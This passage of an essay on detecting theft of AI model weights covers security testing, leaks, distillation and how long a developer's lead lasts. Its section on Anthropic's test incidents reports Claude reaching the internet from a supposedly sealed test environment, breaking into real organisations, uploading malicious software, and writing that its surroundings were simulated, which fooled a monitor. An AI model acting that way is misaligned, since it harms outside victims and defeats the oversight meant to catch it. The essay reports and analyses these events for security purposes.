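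GAO found that some federal agencies had preserved much less data than others, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. In January 2022, more than a year after the discovery, GAO still warned that the attackers might have undetected access to victims' networks, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

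A customer also discovered the intrusion by Storm-0558, the group that used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. The State Department had paid for a premium licence that included a detailed log of who opened which emails, and its analysts had written their own rule for searching it. The rule set off several alerts in June 2023. It had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that customers without the premium service could not see this log.

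Microsoft took another ten days to discover that someone was forging logins with its key, and it never noticed the theft of the key. The intruders had been reading email since at least 15 May. They may have started earlier, but the logs went back only 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024).

In both cases the supplier missed the breach, and its customers found it because the intruders went on to attack them. If a spy agency runs stolen weights in its own data centre, customers have nothing to notice. Outsiders told the victim about the breach in 34% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, and the attackers did so in another 14%, often to demand a ransom. A developer is much less likely to hear from either after a state has copied its weights, so it has to rely mainly on its own monitoring.

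### Anthropic's test incidents

Good records don't help much if nobody reads them, as Anthropic found in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, checking 141,006 test runs in all. Within a day it found three incidents in which its model Claude had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and broken into a real organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April.

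Anthropic contacted the three victims, one of which was a security company, on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had noticed nothing, although Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

In August Anthropic found transcripts that its search had missed, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 10 September 2026). A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic says this wider scan found the same four incidents, which involved seven test runs, and nothing else as serious.

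Anthropic had much better evidence than most victims of spying, because it had a written record of what the models did and the models made no attempt to hide it. The January break-in still went unnoticed for about seven months. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found the hacks "because they started looking for them". Finding the first three took only a day, so a developer that searched its records every week could probably detect break-ins much sooner.

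However, an AI that searches those records can be misled by what people or models write in them. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have caught the incidents. They missed the one that worried the company most, in which Claude had uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. Claude had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic reports that another set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catches this behaviour. A human intruder could similarly mislead a monitor by leaving plausible explanations in work tickets or access requests, so monitoring where data goes is safer than monitoring what someone says about it.

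### What the public knows about stolen weights

The two best-known leaks of model weights had little to do with spies. In February 2023 Meta began sharing LLaMA, a family of language models, with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer.

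In each case the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, and the public learned of the leak because someone published the weights. These leaks therefore don't show how often states steal weights in secret.

Congressman Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, sent letters dated 30 September 2026 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He asked about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and what security they had in place against such theft. None of the companies immediately responded to a request for comment from Reuters, according to Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. As a member of the minority party, Khanna had no power of his own to demand the information.

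Even a full answer would include only the attempts that a company had noticed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen a particular developer's weights. The table shows how far an observer who hears of no theft should lower that estimate. Its figures for how likely the developer is to notice a theft and to disclose it are invented.

| Chance that the developer notices | Chance that it then discloses the theft | Remaining chance that a theft has happened |
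|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 17% |
| 40% | 100% | 13% |
| 90% | 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 100% | 2% |

In the top row, silence is almost no evidence, since it lowers the estimate by only three percentage points. Forcing a developer with poor monitoring to disclose everything it knows makes silence only slightly better evidence. Silence is good evidence only when the developer is both likely to notice a theft and sure to disclose it. Khanna could therefore learn more by also asking how long each company keeps its access logs, how often anyone searches them, and when it last tested whether its staff would notice a large transfer.

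### Could a developer recognise its stolen model?

Mensch said the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps its owner identify it. A developer can make such a mark by training the model to give a strange answer to a secret question. If the developer gives each partner a copy with a different mark, it can also tell whose copy leaked.

To check for the mark, though, the developer has to be able to query the suspect model. That is easy if the thief publishes the model or sells access to it, but impossible if an intelligence service runs it on a private network. The thief can also retrain the model, which may weaken or remove the mark.

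A general resemblance between two models is poor evidence that one's weights were stolen. A model distilled from Claude's outputs may write like Claude, make the same mistakes and even give its name as Claude. Comparing the weights would be much more convincing, because separately trained models don't end up with identical weights, but the developer would need a copy of the suspect model.

If a thief uses a stolen model in secret, spying on the thief may offer the best chance of discovering the theft. Soviet cables exposed Theodore Hall, and the Chinese document on the W88 warhead reached the United States seven years after its date. Finding such evidence depends on luck, and it can arrive long after the secret has lost its value. A government might also hesitate to tell the developer, since a warning could expose its source.

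A cheaper precaution is to put decoys inside the network, such as a large file that looks like the weights of the developer's newest model and that no employee has any reason to open. If anyone reads it, the security team knows at once that something is wrong. There should be almost no false alerts, so the team can investigate every one. A careful spy with help from an insider might still avoid the decoy.

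### Checklists, audits and penetration tests

The easiest way for a developer to look for weaknesses before a theft is to go through a checklist of recommended controls. But people fill in checklists according to what they believe. Anthropic and the partner that built its hacking tests both thought the test environments had no internet access, so either would have ticked the box for that control. Trying to open a web page from inside would have shown that they were wrong. Anthropic now says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal the mistake.

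An audit is better because someone independent examines the records and inspects a sample of the systems. Pentagon auditors exposed the NSA's unfinished security measures this way. But auditors mostly check what a standard requires. Microsoft's cloud services had passed the US government's security assessments before Storm-0558 broke in with an outdated key. The Cyber Safety Review Board later recommended updating the assessment programme and allowing special reviews of approved services after especially serious incidents.

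In a penetration test, the developer hires people to attack its systems within agreed limits. If the testers reach the weights, the developer has proof of a weakness and knows what to fix. If they fail, it learns much less, because testers usually have only a few weeks and a modest budget. Unlike a state, they can't blackmail an engineer, tap a public cable or break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to take part, and they rarely have a stock of zero-days.

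In an essay for IFP, Nevo proposes a much tougher test. Every three months, a red team led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems. The team would use zero-days, physical break-ins and deception, and would start some tests with an employee's login to imitate a corrupt insider. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

These exercises would be the closest available imitation of an OC5 operation, but a team that attacks every quarter can't spend three years getting an agent promoted into the right job, and the agencies might save their best zero-days for foreign targets. The government would also learn from each success how to take the weights itself, which will worry anyone who distrusts both the government and foreign spies. The red team could at least steal a dummy file of the same size, to avoid making a real copy of the weights.

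### What four failed attacks prove

If the red team attacks four times in a year and never gets the weights, the defence could still be one that stops only slightly more than half of such attacks.

If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the attacks are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

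*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With four attacks, *p* is about 53%. An attacker with a 53% chance of success each time would fail four times in a row about 5% of the time. The true success rate may be far lower, but four attacks are too few to show that.

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Time needed at four a year | Success rate that remains possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 95% |
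| 4 | 1 year | 53% |
| 8 | 2 years | 31% |
| 14 | 3½ years | 19% |
| 29 | Just over 7 years | 10% |

The two-year standard requires a top-priority effort to fail 80 to 90% of the time. If such an effort is equivalent to one red-team attack, the developer would have to stop the red team in 14 to 29 consecutive exercises to show that it met the standard. By the last exercise, it would be protecting different models in different buildings, so the early results would no longer describe its defences.

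The calculation also assumes the red team is as good as the real attacker. If the real attacker has more time, more people or better tools, its success rate could be above 53% even after four clean results. Fixing the weaknesses each exercise reveals should improve the defender's odds, but it also means the four attacks tested slightly different defences.

Evidence from outside the tests can justify more confidence than the table does. An engineer who has inspected the hardware cap and measured how fast data can pass through it has good reason to think a quick theft over the network will fail, even if nobody has attempted one. Someone who already thought a defence was strong can therefore reasonably end up with a figure well below 53%, though four exercises give a sceptic little reason to change their mind.

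Developers can get much more data by testing one part of the defence at a time. After Storm-0558's intrusion, Microsoft assigned teams to each of its theories about how the key was stolen. Each team had to try to show how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened again. A developer can run the last of these tests on its weights as often as it likes. A trusted employee tries to smuggle out a dummy file without warning the security team, and someone records how long the team takes to notice. If the team catches all 100 of 100 such attempts, the chance of missing the next one is at most about 3%, at the same level of confidence.

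The 3% applies only to the methods the employee used. A spy may think of a different one, so the people designing the drills should keep changing the methods used. AI agents could run thousands of attacks on a copy of the network, but 1,000 runs by the same model are far from 1,000 independent tests, because the model may overlook the same route every time.

### What outsiders can check

Customers, regulators and rival governments have an interest in knowing whether a developer's defences work, but a full public account of those defences would help attackers. A developer can avoid much of this conflict by publishing its test results and keeping the methods secret. It could say who attacked in the test, for how long and with what powers, whether they reached the weights, how quickly staff noticed, and whether a second test confirmed the repairs. It could leave out network diagrams, product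 names, the settings that trigger an alarm and any unfixed flaws.

Some claims are easy to check without revealing much. An inspector can send test data through the hardware cap and publish the minimum time a theft over that connection would take. A spy who learns that this is 185 days gains little. The inspector would also need to look for other routes the weights could take out, which requires much deeper access.

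A developer can protect its logs in a similar way by giving a regulator a cryptographic hash of them every day. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single entry in the file produces a different string. The regulator would learn nothing about the contents, but an investigator could check years later whether anyone had altered the logs. This wouldn't help if an intruder had stopped the system from recording an entry.

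California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, though they may leave out details for security reasons. The law as passed in 2025 doesn't require an independent audit, so the public has to take most of these descriptions on trust, although a developer can be fined for misleading statements. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer would therefore probably not have to report a theft it knew about if a foreign intelligence service used the stolen model for spying.

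Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. How much this helps detect theft depends on what the evaluators may see. The terms may resemble those of Anthropic's agreement with METR about the test incidents. Under that agreement, METR gets transcripts from before and after the incidents and can interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

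METR is investigating how the models behaved, not whether anyone has stolen them. An evaluator looking for theft would need access logs, network records, permission to run unannounced drills, and staff who know how intelligence services work. But the agreement has already helped expose the fourth break-in. While gathering material for METR to review, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed.

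Evaluators with this much access would themselves become targets for spies. They should therefore work on the developer's machines, without permission to copy the weights, and take away only their conclusions.

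## What should be done if theft can only be delayed, or must be assumed?

A developer that can't prevent theft forever still gains by delaying it. Its lead time is how long it has a capability before a rival gets an equivalent. The lead ends when the rival steals the weights or builds a comparable model itself, whichever happens first. If the rival steals the weights after *T* months and would have caught up unaided after *C* months, the theft shortens the lead by *C* − *T* months, or not at all if the rival has already caught up.

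Suppose a rival would need eight months to catch up on its own. If it steals the weights at the end of month two, the developer loses six months of its lead, compared with two months if the theft happens at the end of month six. Delaying the theft by four months therefore preserves four months of lead, even though the theft still succeeds.

By this measure, meeting the two-year standard (an 80 to 90% chance of keeping the weights for two years) would protect nearly all of the lead. If the risk is the same every day, a developer that meets it loses an average of four to nine days from an eight-month lead. If the chance of keeping the weights for two years is only 50%, the average loss is nearly four weeks. These are averages, and any one developer has a good chance of losing nothing and a smaller chance of losing most of its lead.

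They also assume that the thief takes one model and leaves. Suppose the developer finishes a new model every four months, and the rival needs eight months to match each one.

| Model | Developer finishes it | Rival matches it unaided | Rival has it after one theft | Rival has it if the spy stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 8 | Month 2 | Month 2 |
| B | Month 4 | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 6 |
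| C | Month 8 | Month 16 | Month 16 | Month 10 |

If only model A is stolen, the developer loses most of its lead with that model but has the full eight months again with model B. A spy who stays and copies every model keeps the lead at two months. Discovering a theft is therefore useful even after the model has been copied, because the developer can remove the spy before finishing the next one. The single-theft column is optimistic if model A is good at AI research, since the rival could use it to build its own versions of B and C sooner.

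### How long is the lead?

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's score, which combines many tests, the average gap was about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

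Public test scores may make rivals look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's score, the four-month gap is really nearly eight months.

Epoch also dates each model from its public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them. The figure is a personal estimate, but the reasoning is sound.

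These figures also measure only the past gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now from how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. A theft saves the follower the time it would still have needed, which nobody can measure in advance. That time could be longer than the past gap if chips become harder to get. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States stops Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad and American developers crack down on distillation.

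The lead also depends on the capability. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that people who talk about leading in AI rarely specify which capabilities they mean, by how much or for how long. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of open models at six to seven months as of October 2026. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's committee on China concluded that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's report that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. But five months is not much less than six, so the report is better evidence that a six-month lead is short than that the gap has closed.

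### What distillation does to the value of weights

Rivals can catch up faster by distilling a stronger model. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think it has made their development much faster and less expensive. The companies reached the models partly through "transfer stations", resellers that disguise where the customer is.

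At least one detail in the advisory looks wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025. The general accusation doesn't depend on this detail. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

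The number of months that distillation saves Chinese developers is harder to estimate. According to IFP, whose work ChinaTalk summarises, American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

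Little evidence supports these estimates. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But a weak model has much more to gain from such training than a model already near the frontier.

Sceptics think people exaggerate the effect of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a stronger model's answers give a new model a good start in learning to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan testified to Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. Rivals also learn by working out how others achieved a result. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting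 protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

If distillation does halve the lead, protecting the weights is worth less to a developer that doesn't stop rivals from training on its model's answers. Suppose a rival needs 14 months to catch up without distillation and seven with it. A theft in month two would take 12 months of lead from a developer that has blocked distillation, but only five from one that hasn't.

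Blocking distillation makes the weights more valuable again, both to the developer and to a thief. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences keep working, a state that has relied on distillation will have a stronger reason to try stealing the weights, so the developer should improve its defences against distillation and theft together.

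Distillation is also more limited than theft because it requires access to a model's answers. The models the agencies list appear to be ones that customers could already use or download. Outsiders can't distil a new model while its developer keeps it inside the company, but a spy may be able to copy it. If the developer never releases the model and uses it only for its own research, a rival has to steal it or build an equivalent independently. A developer that mainly wants to keep its lead should therefore protect unreleased models first.

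### How much can a leader slow down?

A longer lead gives developers time to make their models safer without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes pacing, in which companies continue training models but improve them more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

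Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. Current estimates put that lead at four to nine months, which is shorter than the extra year or two he hopes for, so a delay that long would require China to slow down too. His plan does include a third step, in which democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

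Theft shortens the time that a lead gives American companies for extra safety work. With an eight-month lead, they could in principle spend up to eight months on that work. If a spy copies their best model in month two, a rival has it after only two months. The companies may not know about the theft, and could go on working slowly while the rival uses the stolen model to overtake them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls a lead "functionally illusory" if another state can take it overnight.

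Parrack argues that pacing would help with this too, because it would give developers time to secure their systems. That is a good use of the time, but there may not be enough of it, because the current lead would not last until the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

Amodei's limit may be too strict, though, because a rival that depends on following will slow down when the leader does. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save energy. They distil American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data after it has become cheaper. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese ones would lose roughly six months of new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This argument works only if the weights are secure, because a spy inside the company could steal them before the model is released.

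Having more computing power also gives the leader some room to slow down. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast once their models are equally capable. On that estimate, it could work at just over half its full speed without falling behind.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead will ever seem big enough. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that a larger lead would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how large it would need to be. Anthropic hopes for a "commanding lead" by 2028, a phrase that does not specify how many months ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down and says that "whoever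 wins AI wins".

Qian attributes much of this to anxiety. Americans see China lagging on tests, but worry about its engineers, its electricity supply or its data. She argues that these advantages are often exaggerated or matter little at the frontier. For example, of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the extra power for AI without advanced chips. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

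Her criticism shows that Amodei's rule can't guide a decision until someone chooses a number, though it doesn't refute his arithmetic. A government could say, for instance, that it will accept slower progress whenever the estimated lead exceeds six months. Secret theft makes such a threshold harder to apply, because outsiders can't tell from a rival's published models whether it also has a stolen one. Officials who suspect theft can always ask for a longer lead, and no test of Chinese models will reassure them. Better evidence that the weights are still secure would help more than another month of lead.

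### Making a stolen copy less useful

Some people think states will get the weights whatever developers do. Even then, developers can try to limit what a thief does with the copy.

How much a country can do with a model depends on how many chips it has to run it. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, enough to assign several to defence for every one that China used to attack. The gap could widen once both countries set aside computing power for research. Suppose the United States had nine units and China had one, and each used half a unit for research. The United States would have 8.5 units left for other work and China would have 0.5, a 17-fold difference.

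Limiting a rival's access to chips also slows the rival's own research. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The main weakness is that a small team of hackers or weapons researchers could still run the stolen model on a few chips. Chip limits also make theft more attractive to a country that can't train a frontier model itself.

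A developer can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Ordinary safeguards are instilled by training, so a thief can remove them with more training. Thiergart lists this among the main harms of losing the weights, and the House Committee on Homeland Security reports that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's open model would take only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If the developer removes documents about, say, making viruses more contagious from the training data, the model never learns what they contain, so a thief can't get that knowledge by removing the safeguards.

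A thief can restore knowledge that was filtered out of the training data by training the model on the missing documents or including them in a prompt. This would be easy for a top state, which has its own weapons scientists and secret archives. Filtering protects much better against criminals who get the weights later, perhaps after the state has lost control of its copy. Filtering also can't remove the ability to hack without making the model bad at programming, and it may make the model less useful to doctors and biologists.

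### Preparing before the model spreads

Another approach is to use the lead to help everyone else prepare. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, gave defenders a head start on finding flaws. That head start lasts only as long as the lead, so in the earlier example a theft in month two leaves defenders two months instead of eight.

The weakness is that attackers can learn from a fix before users install it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had used published fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser to write working exploits before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Old medical equipment and industrial machines may never get an update. Developers also have to give early users access to the model without giving them the weights.

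Society can prepare for attacks that software fixes don't prevent. Hospitals can practise working without their computers, and banks can keep offline copies of their records. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can check what their customers order. These measures limit the damage from a stolen model even if nobody knows who has it.

These defenses would be useful even if nobody ever stole any weights. The House Committee on Homeland Security describes breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days of each other in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, which anyone could download. The main drawback is that changing how thousands of hospitals and banks work takes years, and an eight-month lead may be over before most of them have approved a budget.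 These defenses also do little to stop a state from using a stolen model to improve its own army or watch its own citizens.

### Sabotage, agreements and not training

Other strategies are meant to influence what rivals do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that major powers can deter each other by threatening sabotage. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would damage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training and, if those failed, going as far as strikes on data centres. A thief that wanted to turn stolen weights into a much more powerful model would need large data centres, which are hard to hide.

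Threatening sabotage is much less useful against a thief who only runs the stolen copy, because a few rooms of chips are easy to hide and the thief can keep spare copies elsewhere. Sabotage could also start a war, especially if the victim blamed the wrong country. Thiergart expects the temptation to sabotage a rival to grow when rivals are evenly matched and AI does much of the research, since the victim might never catch up. She treats this as a reason to keep data centres secure even after China has caught up. This conflicts with deterrence, because SL5 would protect data centres from some of the attacks that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to be able to threaten.

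Negotiated limits would aim for the same restraint without the attacks. If every major power agreed to stop at a certain level of capability, there would be no better model to steal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that even Pause AI, a group that wants to stop AI progress, is mainly asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty that China would also sign. It estimates that more modest safety rules would reduce the United States' advantage by only 1 or 2%.

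An agreement between governments would be difficult to verify. Inspectors could count chips, visit data centres and measure their electricity use, which would make a large secret training project risky. But they couldn't prove that a government had no stolen weights, because a copy can be kept on a disk in a safe. The agreement would therefore have to limit training models and running them at large scale, rather than possessing copies. It would also work better if governments signed it before a theft, because afterwards one side could secretly start with an advantage.

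The only certain way to prevent a model's theft is not to train it. This makes the most sense for a model whose theft would do far more harm than its use would do good, such as one built to design pathogens. Amodei rejects this approach for AI in general because he thinks it would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

How long a developer can delay the danger by holding back a model depends on its rivals. If another company is a few months behind and trains the same kind of model, the delay is only those few months. If the nearest rival has been relying on distillation, the delay could be longer, because that rival would have no finished model to learn from. A developer can also hold back only some of a model's capabilities, for instance by not giving it the extra training that would make it an expert hacker.

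### If theft is likely but not certain

Several of these strategies would be worthwhile even if developers had a good chance of keeping their weights.

| Strategy | Worth doing if theft is only likely? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting a thief's chips | Yes | It also slows the rival's own research |
| Filtering out dangerous knowledge | Yes, for narrow weapons knowledge | It also protects against misuse by customers |
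| Giving defenders early access | Yes | Each month without a theft gives them more time |
| Preparing society | Yes | Open models may have similar abilities within months |
| Threatening sabotage | Probably not | The risk of war exists even if nobody steals anything |
| Negotiating limits | Yes | Limits also cover models that rivals build themselves |
| Not training the model | Only if a theft would do extreme harm | It gives up the benefits even if the weights would have stayed safe |

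The decision whether to train a model depends most on the probability of theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion, and that its theft would do $200 billion more harm than would occur anyway once rivals caught up. If the chance of theft is 60%, the expected harm is $120 billion and the developer shouldn't train the model. If better security reduces the chance to 20%, the expected harm falls to $40 billion and training is worthwhile.

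Someone who treats theft as certain would reject the model in both cases and see no point in paying for the security that distinguishes them. A developer that faces a 60% risk today could instead postpone training until its defences are better. It could wait longer if its rivals were waiting too.
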